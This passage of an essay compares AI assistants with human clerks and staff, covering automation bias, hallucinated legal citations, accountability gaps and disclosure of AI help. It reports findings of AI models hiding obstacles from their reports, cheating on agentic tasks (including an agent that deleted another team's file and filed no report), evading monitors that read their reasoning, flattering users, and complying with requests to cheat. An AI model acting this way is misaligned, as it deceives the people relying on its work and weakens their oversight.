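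The damage was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts then moved their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38. Those 38 were about 7% of all assessments, and the rate must have been higher among the cases where the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

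*Trusting the Tool* also cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide first, though the tasks were too different from reading mammograms for a direct comparison. This supports Schlegel's rule that judges and their staff should study a case before they give it to an AI model. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested AI on his own trial record, suggests writing the draft first and having the AI question it, which is another way to avoid anchoring on a machine's answer.

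*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that looked for it but didn't find it. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. A lawyer who could face a fine should therefore do better than an online worker, provided she reads the draft.

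Many programmers no longer check what an AI has drafted for them. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, someone who wants to change a project submits a *pull request*, which other people can review before accepting it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked these requests in open-source AI projects. Where the researchers detected no AI use, somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of requests, much the same as in early 2024. For people running fleets of AI agents, whose work had always received less review, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place.

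It isn't clear that the code has become worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that was pushing its programmers to double their output. The programmers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than they did other changes, but they also followed them with new features more often, by almost the same margin. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't trace each fix to the change that had made it necessary. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, which a lawyer can't do with a brief.

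### Errors that don't look like a junior's

A judge who has worked with a clerk for six months knows what to look for in her clerk's drafts. He may be careless with dates but reliable on precedent. When he is struggling with an issue, his prose may get vaguer, or he may tell her. She can then spend her time on the pages most likely to be wrong.

An AI draft gives a judge fewer clues to its errors than a clerk's draft does. An invented case comes with a plausible name, a court and a page number, in the same assured prose as the real ones. A judge can safely assume that a clerk who explains a precedent well hasn't made it up, but with an AI model she has to check. She also can't rely on a new version of the model to behave like the old one.

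A confident tone doesn't help the signer much either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) put 60 legal cases to each of three chatbots and counted the errors they made with high confidence. ChatGPT made four, Perplexity nine and Meta AI 19. It seems plausible that fluent, assured prose makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

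*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who never had rated it at 2.8. Careful checkers will find more fakes, so this doesn't prove that bad experiences make people careful. But if they do, reviewers will become less careful as models improve, because a lawyer who has looked up 500 citations and found them all sound won't look very hard at the next one.

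### What lawyers have to check

American lawyers already have rules on supervising helpers who aren't lawyers. Most states base theirs on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3. Kansas's version, Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have safeguards in place. It also requires the direct supervisor to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the helper's conduct is compatible with a lawyer's duties. Under the Model Rule, a lawyer is responsible for a helper's misconduct only if she ordered it or knowingly ratified it, or if she was a manager or supervisor who learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

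A lawyer whose paralegal secretly invents a citation may therefore have complied with this rule if she supervised him reasonably. That standard makes sense for a paralegal, who has his own reasons to be honest and can lose his job. It would be too lenient for AI, but lawyers' other duties cover the cases it misses.

The association's ethics committee applied those duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must see that people follow them. How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested a tool on some contracts and found its summaries accurate, she may not need to read every contract in a larger batch. But before filing anything in court, she must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling precedent.

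The committee's distinction is sensible, because a client can often tolerate a small error rate in a thousand contract summaries, while one invented precedent can discredit a whole brief. But it means the lawyer in the example has to spend the four hours, and probably more time looking for what the draft left out. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would require lawyers, in a comment on their duty of candour, to ensure that no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

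Not everyone does this. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions, mostly ones in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, about two thirds came from the United States, according to figures that the legal software company Vaquill (2026) took from the site. Charlotin says his coverage is strongest there because court information is easier to get.

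The numbers have been falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI for the decline, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He is probably right about wholly invented cases, though some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. But the database can include only errors that somebody noticed, and a nonexistent case is much easier to notice than a brief's overstatement of a real one.

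Courts commonly respond with a warning, a fine of up to several thousand dollars, or an order to pay the other side's costs. They also refer some lawyers for discipline. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the resulting brief without looking up its cases, several of which didn't exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

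Fines of that size give lawyers little financial reason to check. If the lawyer in the example charges $400 an hour, four hours of checking cost $1,600. If one in ten briefs with a false citation led to a $5,000 fine, she would pay an average of about $275 a brief in fines by skipping the checks. The client's case and her reputation are much better reasons to check.

### When the assistant is better than its checker

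A lawyer who looks up an invented case will see at once that it is missing. In harder work, a reviewer may think a correct answer is wrong.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and other tools, got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found that the AI was right in every case and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

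*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem in an older set of physics questions written by experts. Of 98 questions that failed an audit, the researchers traced 86 to errors in the test, four to the grading and eight to the model.

A less able reviewer can still be useful if she handles disagreement well. Suppose, again for illustration, that an assistant is right 98% of the time and its reviewer 90% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. When only one of them is right, it will be the assistant about 84% of the time, so a reviewer who always overrules it will make the work worse. But if she investigates each disagreement until she knows who made the mistake, the only errors left will be in problems that both got wrong. These are about 0.2% of the total, a tenth of the assistant's error rate.

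To get this benefit, she has to work out her own answer first and be able to tell which of the two is right. In physics, that could mean spending a day checking an answer that cost $3. This may be worthwhile for a result that other people will build on, but nobody will do it for every calculation.

Physicians in a 2024 trial seem to have had trouble using an AI model that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that about 25 doctors with access to the model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected good advice, but having a person in charge evidently reduced accuracy.

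As models improve, their remaining mistakes will probably be harder to see. In *TheoPhysEval*, some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert, such as using five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and its errors were subtle. In one case, it took its starting data from a relevant paper even though the question specified different data. A busy reviewer who knew the paper might well have recognized the numbers and been reassured.

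### What is left for the reviewer to do

Looking up sources is still worthwhile because a person can confirm a quotation without being able to write the argument around it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when checking its output is much easier than doing the task alone, but can increase over-reliance in other settings. A link to a page of the trial transcript, like the ones Rodriguez got from Merlin, is therefore more useful than a paragraph explaining why the AI is right.

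Testing a sample suits work where the principal needs to know the error rate and can accept a few errors. For *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had an AI agent write their analysis scripts, compute the statistics and draft the paper. AI agents also labelled 90 changes to software, and the three researchers checked 30 each. For another part of the study, they wrote that "no person checked these codes". They reviewed the analysis and the text and took full responsibility for the paper. They can't vouch for each unchecked code, but they can answer for the decision not to check, and because they disclosed it, readers can decide how much it matters.

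A second AI system can check far more than a person has time for. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. The best, GPT-5, caught 84.4%, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were wrong. If it did as well on the 40-citation brief and the lawyer resolved each warning correctly, the chance that the brief still contained a false citation would fall from 55% to about 12%, a much better result than checking five at random. However, the models struggled with subtle errors, and litigants who can't afford commercial legal databases can't give a checker the same access to the law.

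The second system also needs some independence from the first. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a false claim about a piece of work can change an AI judge's verdict on it, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing this influence also removed some helpful corrections. It would be safer to give the second system the draft and the sources without the first system's assurance that everything is in order, especially because AI agents sometimes leave problems out of their reports.

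AI checkers sometimes read what people skip. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. One was impressed that an AI had found a flaw in a paper's code, and remarked that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". But another scientist confirmed a criticism by asking Claude Code, an AI tool. A person who does that learns that two systems agree, which is useful if they rarely make the same mistakes.

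Finally, a principal can judge the aim of the work and leave the steps to others. Chandra and colleagues think physicists still need to judge the aim, because current agents have poor taste in problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting. A judge can likewise ask whether a draft answers the question the parties raised, and whether she would apply its rule to the next case. She can do that without being a better lawyer than the model, just as a minister can choose between two railway routes without checking the engineers' calculations.

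But a principal often needs the steps to know which aims are possible. When Chandra and colleagues turned off web search, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible. A physicist who had reviewed only the aims would have had no reason to doubt those rejections, and might have dropped both projects.

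## What is lost when the assistant cannot be held to account?

A principal who can't check every step has to rely on her assistant to tell her what went wrong. A clerk owes the judge candour, and she can dismiss him if he hides a problem. An AI model has no job to lose, so its training, the contract with its developer and the records of its work have to replace the duties and career worries that restrain a clerk. They replace some of these much better than others.

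### Does the assistant report its problems?

Suppose a judge asks for a summary of a five-day trial, and the file for the third day won't open. A good clerk would tell her. An AI model that doesn't mention the problem can still produce a summary in which every sentence is true, so checking each sentence against the transcript won't reveal the gap.

OpenAI found more omissions of this kind in its newest models, released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the two models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. It also reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI's safety report on the models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page on "Blocker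 Deception". Instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, made the omissions much rarer.

A judge doesn't have to ask a clerk to mention a missing transcript. A principal can ask a model to list whatever it couldn't open or finish, but one who doesn't know that the model may leave this out won't think to ask. It would be safer to have ordinary software record which files the model opened, because that record doesn't depend on the model's report.

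Some agents also fake success. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

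GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate in this test, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In OpenAI's test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles more often than its predecessor. These results are compatible because a model can do its work honestly and still report on it badly.

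A principal can lower her risk a great deal by choosing a better model, much as a judge does by choosing a better clerk. But even if the 0.8% rate held for ordinary work, someone who delegated 50 tasks would have about a one in three chance of being cheated at least once. At 4.1%, the chance would be 88%. Real work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. Nobody seems to have given law clerks a comparable test, so the best models may already be more honest than some clerks.

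The sanctions for an AI model differ from those for a human assistant. A judge who catches a model hiding a mistake can do little more than complain or switch to a competitor, because only the developer can retrain it.

### Whose secrets and whose interests?

A clerk has to keep the judge's secrets. An AI model won't leak them to a journalist, but the company that runs it may store the conversation. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers suing the company might need them as evidence. The order ended that autumn and didn't cover some business customers, but it preserved the conversations of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

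A good contract can reduce this risk by requiring the company to delete conversations promptly and not train models on them. A judge could reasonably trust such a contract more than the discretion of a clerk in his twenties, since a company that breaks its promise has money to lose.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with by contract. A clerk with shares in one of the parties has to stay off the case. A model has no shares or relatives, but its developer has interests. A judge hearing a copyright claim against OpenAI could hardly let one of the company's employees draft her opinion. She should also avoid asking ChatGPT to do it, even if she has no evidence that its drafts favour the company.

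A developer can influence a model without meaning to. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. xAI explained that when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should look up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

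A developer can also change an assistant that people already depend on. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A judge who had learned how much weight to give the model's praise of her reasoning would have had to relearn it, probably without knowing why. Law schools also shape clerks, but they can't change a clerk's character overnight in the middle of a case.

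The nearest human parallel to an AI developer's influence over its model is Wyeth's control over its ghostwriters. But Wyeth had a message to place in each article, while an AI developer usually has no view on who should win a contract dispute. The developer mostly influences the model's general habits, such as how readily it agrees with its user. A principal can test for some of these habits by asking for the opposite conclusion and seeing whether the model supports it just as strongly.

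### Would the assistant refuse?

A clerk may refuse to write a finding that the evidence contradicts. The refusal protects the losing side, and also the judge if she was about to make a foolish decision. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines both the people giving dishonest orders and the assistants receiving them.

In their first experiment, 597 people took part in a task with ten die rolls. Each roll paid one US cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Participants in one group saw the rolls privately and reported the results themselves, and about 95% were honest. The others told a machine how to report:

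- Some had to specify what it should report for each possible roll, and about 75% of them chose honest rules.
- Some trained it by picking one of three sets of example data, and about half of them picked the honest set.
- Some only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% of them chose full accuracy.

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

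Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so someone who turned it one notch towards profit was scored as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported die rolls. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because people could profit from lies without stating them.

Vague orders also make a principal less able to answer for the result. Someone who writes a rule telling a machine to report every die roll as a six knows what she did, but someone who asks it for maximum profit can later say, perhaps truthfully, that she didn't know how it would get it. A lawyer is in a similar position if she tells an AI model to write the most persuasive brief it can and the brief misstates a precedent.

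In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked more of it from machines. About half of the human agents told to cheat fully refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. But GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax evasion task that was closer to ordinary life.

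These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. The human agents were also strangers doing a small paid task. A clerk who needs the judge's recommendation might find it harder to refuse, although he would risk much more by going along with a fraud.

The researchers found that prohibitions worked best when they were forceful, named the task and appeared alongside the user's instructions. Even these usually failed to eliminate cheating. Such prohibitions are also hard to use widely, because somebody has to foresee each form of dishonesty and write a rule against it. A dishonest principal won't write the rule herself, and her request may look innocent to anyone who doesn't know the case. For example, "Set out the evidence for the state" is a proper request from the state's lawyer, but not from a judge who wants to avoid reading the other side's evidence.

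### Can anyone question the assistant afterwards?

Historians know about Louis Lusky's part in the *Carolene Products* footnote partly because he wrote about it. An investigator can also put a former assistant under oath, and the assistant can go to prison for lying, but an AI model can't swear an oath. *Authorship and ChatGPT*, a philosophy article, argues that nobody can explain or justify what a ChatGPT text says, because nobody chose its words to communicate a message.

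The article considers the reply that OpenAI's programmers or directors are answerable for the text. They can explain how they designed and tested the model, but they couldn't tell a losing party why a draft in her case relied on one precedent and ignored another. The model itself could only guess at the reason unless it had access to the original session.

Yet an AI system can leave a much better record than a clerk does. A log can show each instruction, source opened and version of the draft, with the times. Clerks' memories fade, and most former clerks keep their work secret. Orin Kerr could describe his 30 rounds of prompting about the Burr transcripts in some detail, but few judges could give as much detail about an opinion from last year.

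An investigator can also run the model again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a clerk. If a losing party complains that a draft ignored her key affidavit, the investigator can generate the draft a hundred times without it and see whether that makes any difference.

The reply therefore largely succeeds for questions about what happened, provided somebody kept the log and the developer still offers the same version of the model. It is weaker for questions about why. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but this text may leave out what mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A log also doesn't help a losing party who can't see it.

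### One assistant for everybody

A clerk works for one judge, while a single AI model may work for thousands. Suppose 1,000 judges have to interpret the same new statute. If each has a clerk with an independent 2% chance of misreading it, about 20 judges will start from a wrong reading. Their rulings will conflict with those of the other 980, and lawyers will notice. If all the judges instead rely on one model with a 2% chance of misreading the statute, the average number of errors is still 20, but there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 judges will start from the same wrong reading. The appeals courts would then have no conflicting rulings to alert them to the error.

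Real models fall in between, because their answers vary with the wording of the question. A shared mistake is also easier to correct once someone has found it, since the developer can fix it for every user at once. But the fix won't reopen cases judges have already decided.

The same model can also work for both sides. Agency law generally forbids a human agent to do this unless both principals consent. If a developer keeps its customers' conversations separate, neither side has much reason to worry that the other will learn its secrets. But a court relies on each side to look for what the other has missed. If a model overlooks an important precedent while drafting the plaintiff's brief, it may overlook it again when the defendant or the judge uses it.

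Mississippi's lawyers caught the errors in Judge Wingate's order, but they would have been much less likely to spot a missing precedent if their own research tool had also missed it. Lawyers and courts could reduce this risk by using models from different developers, though models with similar training may still make some of the same mistakes.

### Can there be nobody to blame?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. People normally blame a machine's operator only if he could have known what it would do and could have controlled it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it. Matthias argued that neither has enough control to deserve blame, so society must either stop using such machines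 or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

But someone can be to blame for relying on something she knows is unpredictable. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief unread knew that a citation might be false, even if she couldn't have known which one. Baum and colleagues point out that the person who sets an AI agent to work has a chance to take precautions beforehand, and so did the lawyer.

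Matthias's argument still applies to errors that remain when everyone has taken proper care. If a clerk fools a careful judge with a forged source, the clerk is to blame. If a model fabricates an equally convincing source and its developer was careful too, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The victim could still be compensated, because the law could make signers or developers pay without fault, as it does with employers. But the victim may also want somebody to admit having done wrong, and the law can't bring that about by deciding who pays.

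The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that too much blame falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human, who had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although the control room had given them misleading information.

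Most of the principals in this comparison are not much like those operators. A judge chooses whether to use AI, can reject its draft, and gets the credit if the opinion is good, so it is fair to blame her for signing it unread. Elish's description better fits people in junior positions. An official whose department gives her an AI tool and expects 200 decisions a day can't review them properly, and her signature mainly protects the people who set the target. The blame should fall on whoever has the power to slow the work down or stop using the tool.

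People do not always blame the nearest human. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung had people converse through a messaging app that suggested replies. When the conversation went badly, participants held their human partner less responsible if AI had been involved. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues found that people assigned responsibility for an AI system's work differently depending on whether it was described as a tool or an agent. A firm that says "the AI made an error" may therefore escape some of the blame through its wording.

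### Less credit, but the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use AI can lose credit for good work but still be blamed for bad work. Credit usually requires skill or effort, and a scholar who publishes an article generated from a one-sentence prompt has shown little of either. The scholar may therefore deserve little praise if the article is brilliant, but plenty of criticism if it is wrong, because carelessness is enough for blame.

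Later experiments partly supported this as a description of how people judge. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked people in four countries about someone who had used an AI model to produce something beneficial or harmful. Participants generally gave the user more credit if the model had been trained on the user's own earlier writing, but blamed the user for harmful results about as much either way.

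The asymmetry is weaker if choosing and checking are skills. In the spanning-tree paper, three authors verified and simplified a proof that GPT-6.2 Astra had mostly supplied. They deserve real credit for that, even if less than the proof's inventor would. Film producers and laboratory heads also earn credit for work that others carried out. How much credit a user deserves depends on what she did between the request and the final text.

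The asymmetry also depends on people knowing about the help. A principal who doesn't disclose it gets full credit as well as full blame, so the asymmetry gives her a reason to hide what the AI did.

### Deloitte's refund

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that penalises jobseekers on welfare who miss appointments or other obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, including a book it attributed to a law professor at his university. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the final instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations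 were unchanged.

Deloitte had signed the contract and sold the report, so everyone knew whom to pursue, whatever GPT-4o did, and Matthias's responsibility gap did not arise. The firm was not a moral crumple zone either, since it had chosen the tool and could have checked the references. Until Rudge spoke up, it also had full credit for research that nobody had done.

The refund partly settled who pays, but it is harder to say who had reached the report's conclusions. If the recommendations rested on the false sources, they should have been reconsidered once those sources were removed. Otherwise, the sources had been cited only for appearance. The department's assurance would have been more convincing if a named consultant had explained what the recommendations rested on and defended them without the false sources. If a human research assistant had invented the book, Deloitte could have questioned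 that person about the rest of the report.

### Judgment that nobody owns

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) calls a judgment "unowned" if AI has shaped it and no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye thinks institutions pay too much attention to whether someone used AI, disclosed it or can be caught using it, and should instead ask who understands the judgment, endorses it and will correct it if it does harm.

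Ye's main example is peer review. One reviewer reads a paper, forms her own view and has an AI model polish the wording. Another submits objections that a model generated and that he can't explain. Only the second has failed to do the job. A third reviewer might check a model's criticism against the paper before adopting it. Ye would accept this because the reviewer can defend the criticism as her own.

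The International Conference on Machine Learning tried to police reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Its strict track banned the models, while a more permissive track let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their prose but limited delegation of the assessment itself. The organisers planted hidden prompts to catch violations of the strict policy, then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break it. Ye objects that detecting a model's involvement reveals little about which parts the reviewer delegated or whether he could defend them.

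The objection is right about what detection can show, but a bit unfair to the conference. A reviewer who agreed not to use AI and then used it broke a promise, whether or not he understood the review. A flat ban is also much easier to enforce than a requirement that reviewers understand their reviews.

Ye proposes that institutions set checkpoints at which somebody must take responsibility for a particular judgment. In peer review, these could cover a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. Ye doubts that fuller records could replace these checkpoints, because a log can show where a criticism came from but not whether the reviewer adopted it. Logging may also lead people to hide their AI use. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate but avoided telling colleagues, who might have thought them lazy.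 These journalists may have taken full responsibility for their judgments, but they expected to lose credit if they admitted how they worked.

The checkpoints are weak because a careless reviewer can tick a box saying that he understands the review, then ask the model to write his reply when the paper's authors object. Peer review has long had a related problem, because professors sometimes submit their students' reviews as their own. The student understands the objections, even if the editor doesn't know her name. When a reviewer submits an AI review he hasn't read, the editor knows his name, but nobody understands the objections. The editor could check whether a reviewer understands the review by telephoning him and asking him to explain one of the objections. This would also catch a professor who hadn't read his student's review.

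## Should AI users have to disclose help when people with staff do not?

Readers seldom object when a senator's aide writes her newspaper column, but they may mock a tenant who used an AI model to write to the same newspaper. The law professor Lawrence Lessig (2026), in *Against AI-shaming*, objects to shaming people for using AI, though he doesn't use it to write himself. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, reproduces a passage with the main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

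1. Important people constantly have others write for them and prepare them to speak.
2. Everybody understands this and has adapted to it by ignoring it.
3. AI gives ordinary people the same kind of help.
4. People should judge the same kind of help in the same way, whoever gets it.
5. People therefore shouldn't shame ordinary AI users unless they also shame the powerful for using staff.

In the passage, Lessig assumes that AI help is the same kind of help as help from staff and deserves the same treatment. His argument needs both assumptions. In December he returned to the subject in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026), which is about the rise of AI-written judicial opinions.

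Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, describes the insult in the title as a classist slur. On this view, knowledge workers shame AI users partly to protect their profession's status from people who could now do the same work.

In a definition quoted by Tech Policy Press, Rachel McNealis says AI shaming means criticising AI use as "deceitful, lazy, or inherently inferior to human effort". Lessig's comparison is a good reply to the charges of deceit and laziness, at least if the senator is guilty of neither. Readers can judge the quality of the tenant's letter by reading it. But *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI* (2026) acknowledges that some people object to AI companies themselves, and that objection doesn't apply to a senator's aide.

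Lessig's argument is about shame, and whether people should disclose AI help is a separate question. Someone could think the tenant did nothing shameful and still want a line under her letter mentioning AI. In practice, though, people who expect to be shamed for using AI have a good reason not to disclose it.

### Is AI use becoming an open secret?

Readers can infer from a senator's job that she has staff, but many tenants write without AI, so readers can't infer from a tenant's letter that she used it. If neither discloses the help, the senator therefore leaves fewer readers with a false belief than the tenant does.

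This difference may be shrinking. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Many of them probably keep quiet about it, as the journalists in Chinese newsrooms did, so AI use at work seems to be becoming widely known but often undisclosed.

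But these figures are too low for a reader to infer much about a particular document. Nearly every prepared presidential speech has a speechwriter, while almost half of employees use AI less than a few times a year, if at all. The figures also include uses other than writing, such as searching for information or fixing a spreadsheet. If a colleague sends you a well-written memo, you can't assume AI wrote it, and you may well credit her for the prose.

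Lessig also overstates how far people have adapted to hidden human help. People criticised Kristi Noem when she blamed a ghostwriter for her memoir's mistakes, and they criticised academics who signed articles by Wyeth's hired writers. A rich student who pays someone to write his essay is cheating just as much as a poor one who gets it from AI. People who object to AI help in such cases are already being consistent.

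The argument is much stronger when readers need only the sender's endorsement. A tenant who writes to her landlord about a broken boiler needs him to know that the boiler is broken and that she wants it fixed. Her claim is just as good if a friend with legal training or an AI model wrote the letter. The landlord probably has a lawyer to write his reply, and it would be unfair to think less of the tenant for getting help too.

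### Should the powerful disclose more?

People could also meet Lessig's demand for consistency by expecting more openness from the powerful. He accepts this, at least rhetorically: "let's shame the relatively powerful for using staff."

Some additional openness would carry little risk. A senator could publish a page explaining that her staff draft her columns and that she approves each one. A court could explain how its judges use clerks, which would help litigants who don't know that clerks draft opinions. Neither would have to identify the person who wrote a particular sentence. Naming a clerk on each opinion would be riskier, because lawyers might look for his private views in it or try to influence him in the next case.

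But the same duty could affect the two groups very differently. A senator who admits that an aide wrote her column still has a voting record and a well-known name, while a job applicant who admits that AI wrote her cover letter may have nothing else to show the employer. If disclosure makes readers think less of the writer, it will probably hurt the applicant more.

A duty to disclose only AI help would be worse still. Suppose two neighbours are campaigning against each other over a parking scheme. One pays a consultant to write her leaflet and the other uses AI. If only the neighbour who used AI has to disclose it, the rule favours the one with more money, even though the leaflets might be equally accurate and equally far from what their senders could have written alone.

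### What happens when writing takes no effort?

An editor who received 500 carefully argued letters about a bus route could once assume that many people cared enough to spend an evening writing. If each letter now takes a minute, the editor can't assume that. The senator's column is different because her office had to use an aide's paid time, which could have gone to other work.

In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law professor Matthew Sag describes reading about 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables in a year. Only one seemed to be pure "AI slop", but many others showed what he took to be signs of AI drafting, which he meant as a criticism. It used to be easier to spot an author who hadn't read the literature, because the paper was usually badly written too. Sag wants to know how much work, and what kind, an author should do before asking others to read a paper.

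This is a serious objection to treating AI exactly like staff, since few people have enough staff to flood a newspaper with letters. It's less clear that the objection justifies shaming AI users. Farsight's *Chat-shaming* describes shame as a hidden mechanism of social control that still operates even though AI has upset the balance between effort and reward. Shame is a poor way to restore that balance, because it falls on anyone who admits to using AI, however hard they worked.

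A simple label has the same fault. One tenant may spend an hour telling a model about her bus journeys and correcting its draft, while another types a single line, but both letters would be labelled "written with AI". The editor would learn more by asking each tenant which stop she uses. A conference could likewise limit each author to one submission, or ask what the author had checked.

### What do people lose by disclosing AI use?

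Most experiments on disclosure over the past several years have found that it makes readers think less of the work or the person who did it. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a 2022 paper whose title states its result, *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers rate the same text differently when they know AI helped with it. First, 407 people each wrote an essay or a short story of 200 to 250 words. Some wrote alone, some used ChatGPT only to edit, and others had it write the first draft and then directed the revisions. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

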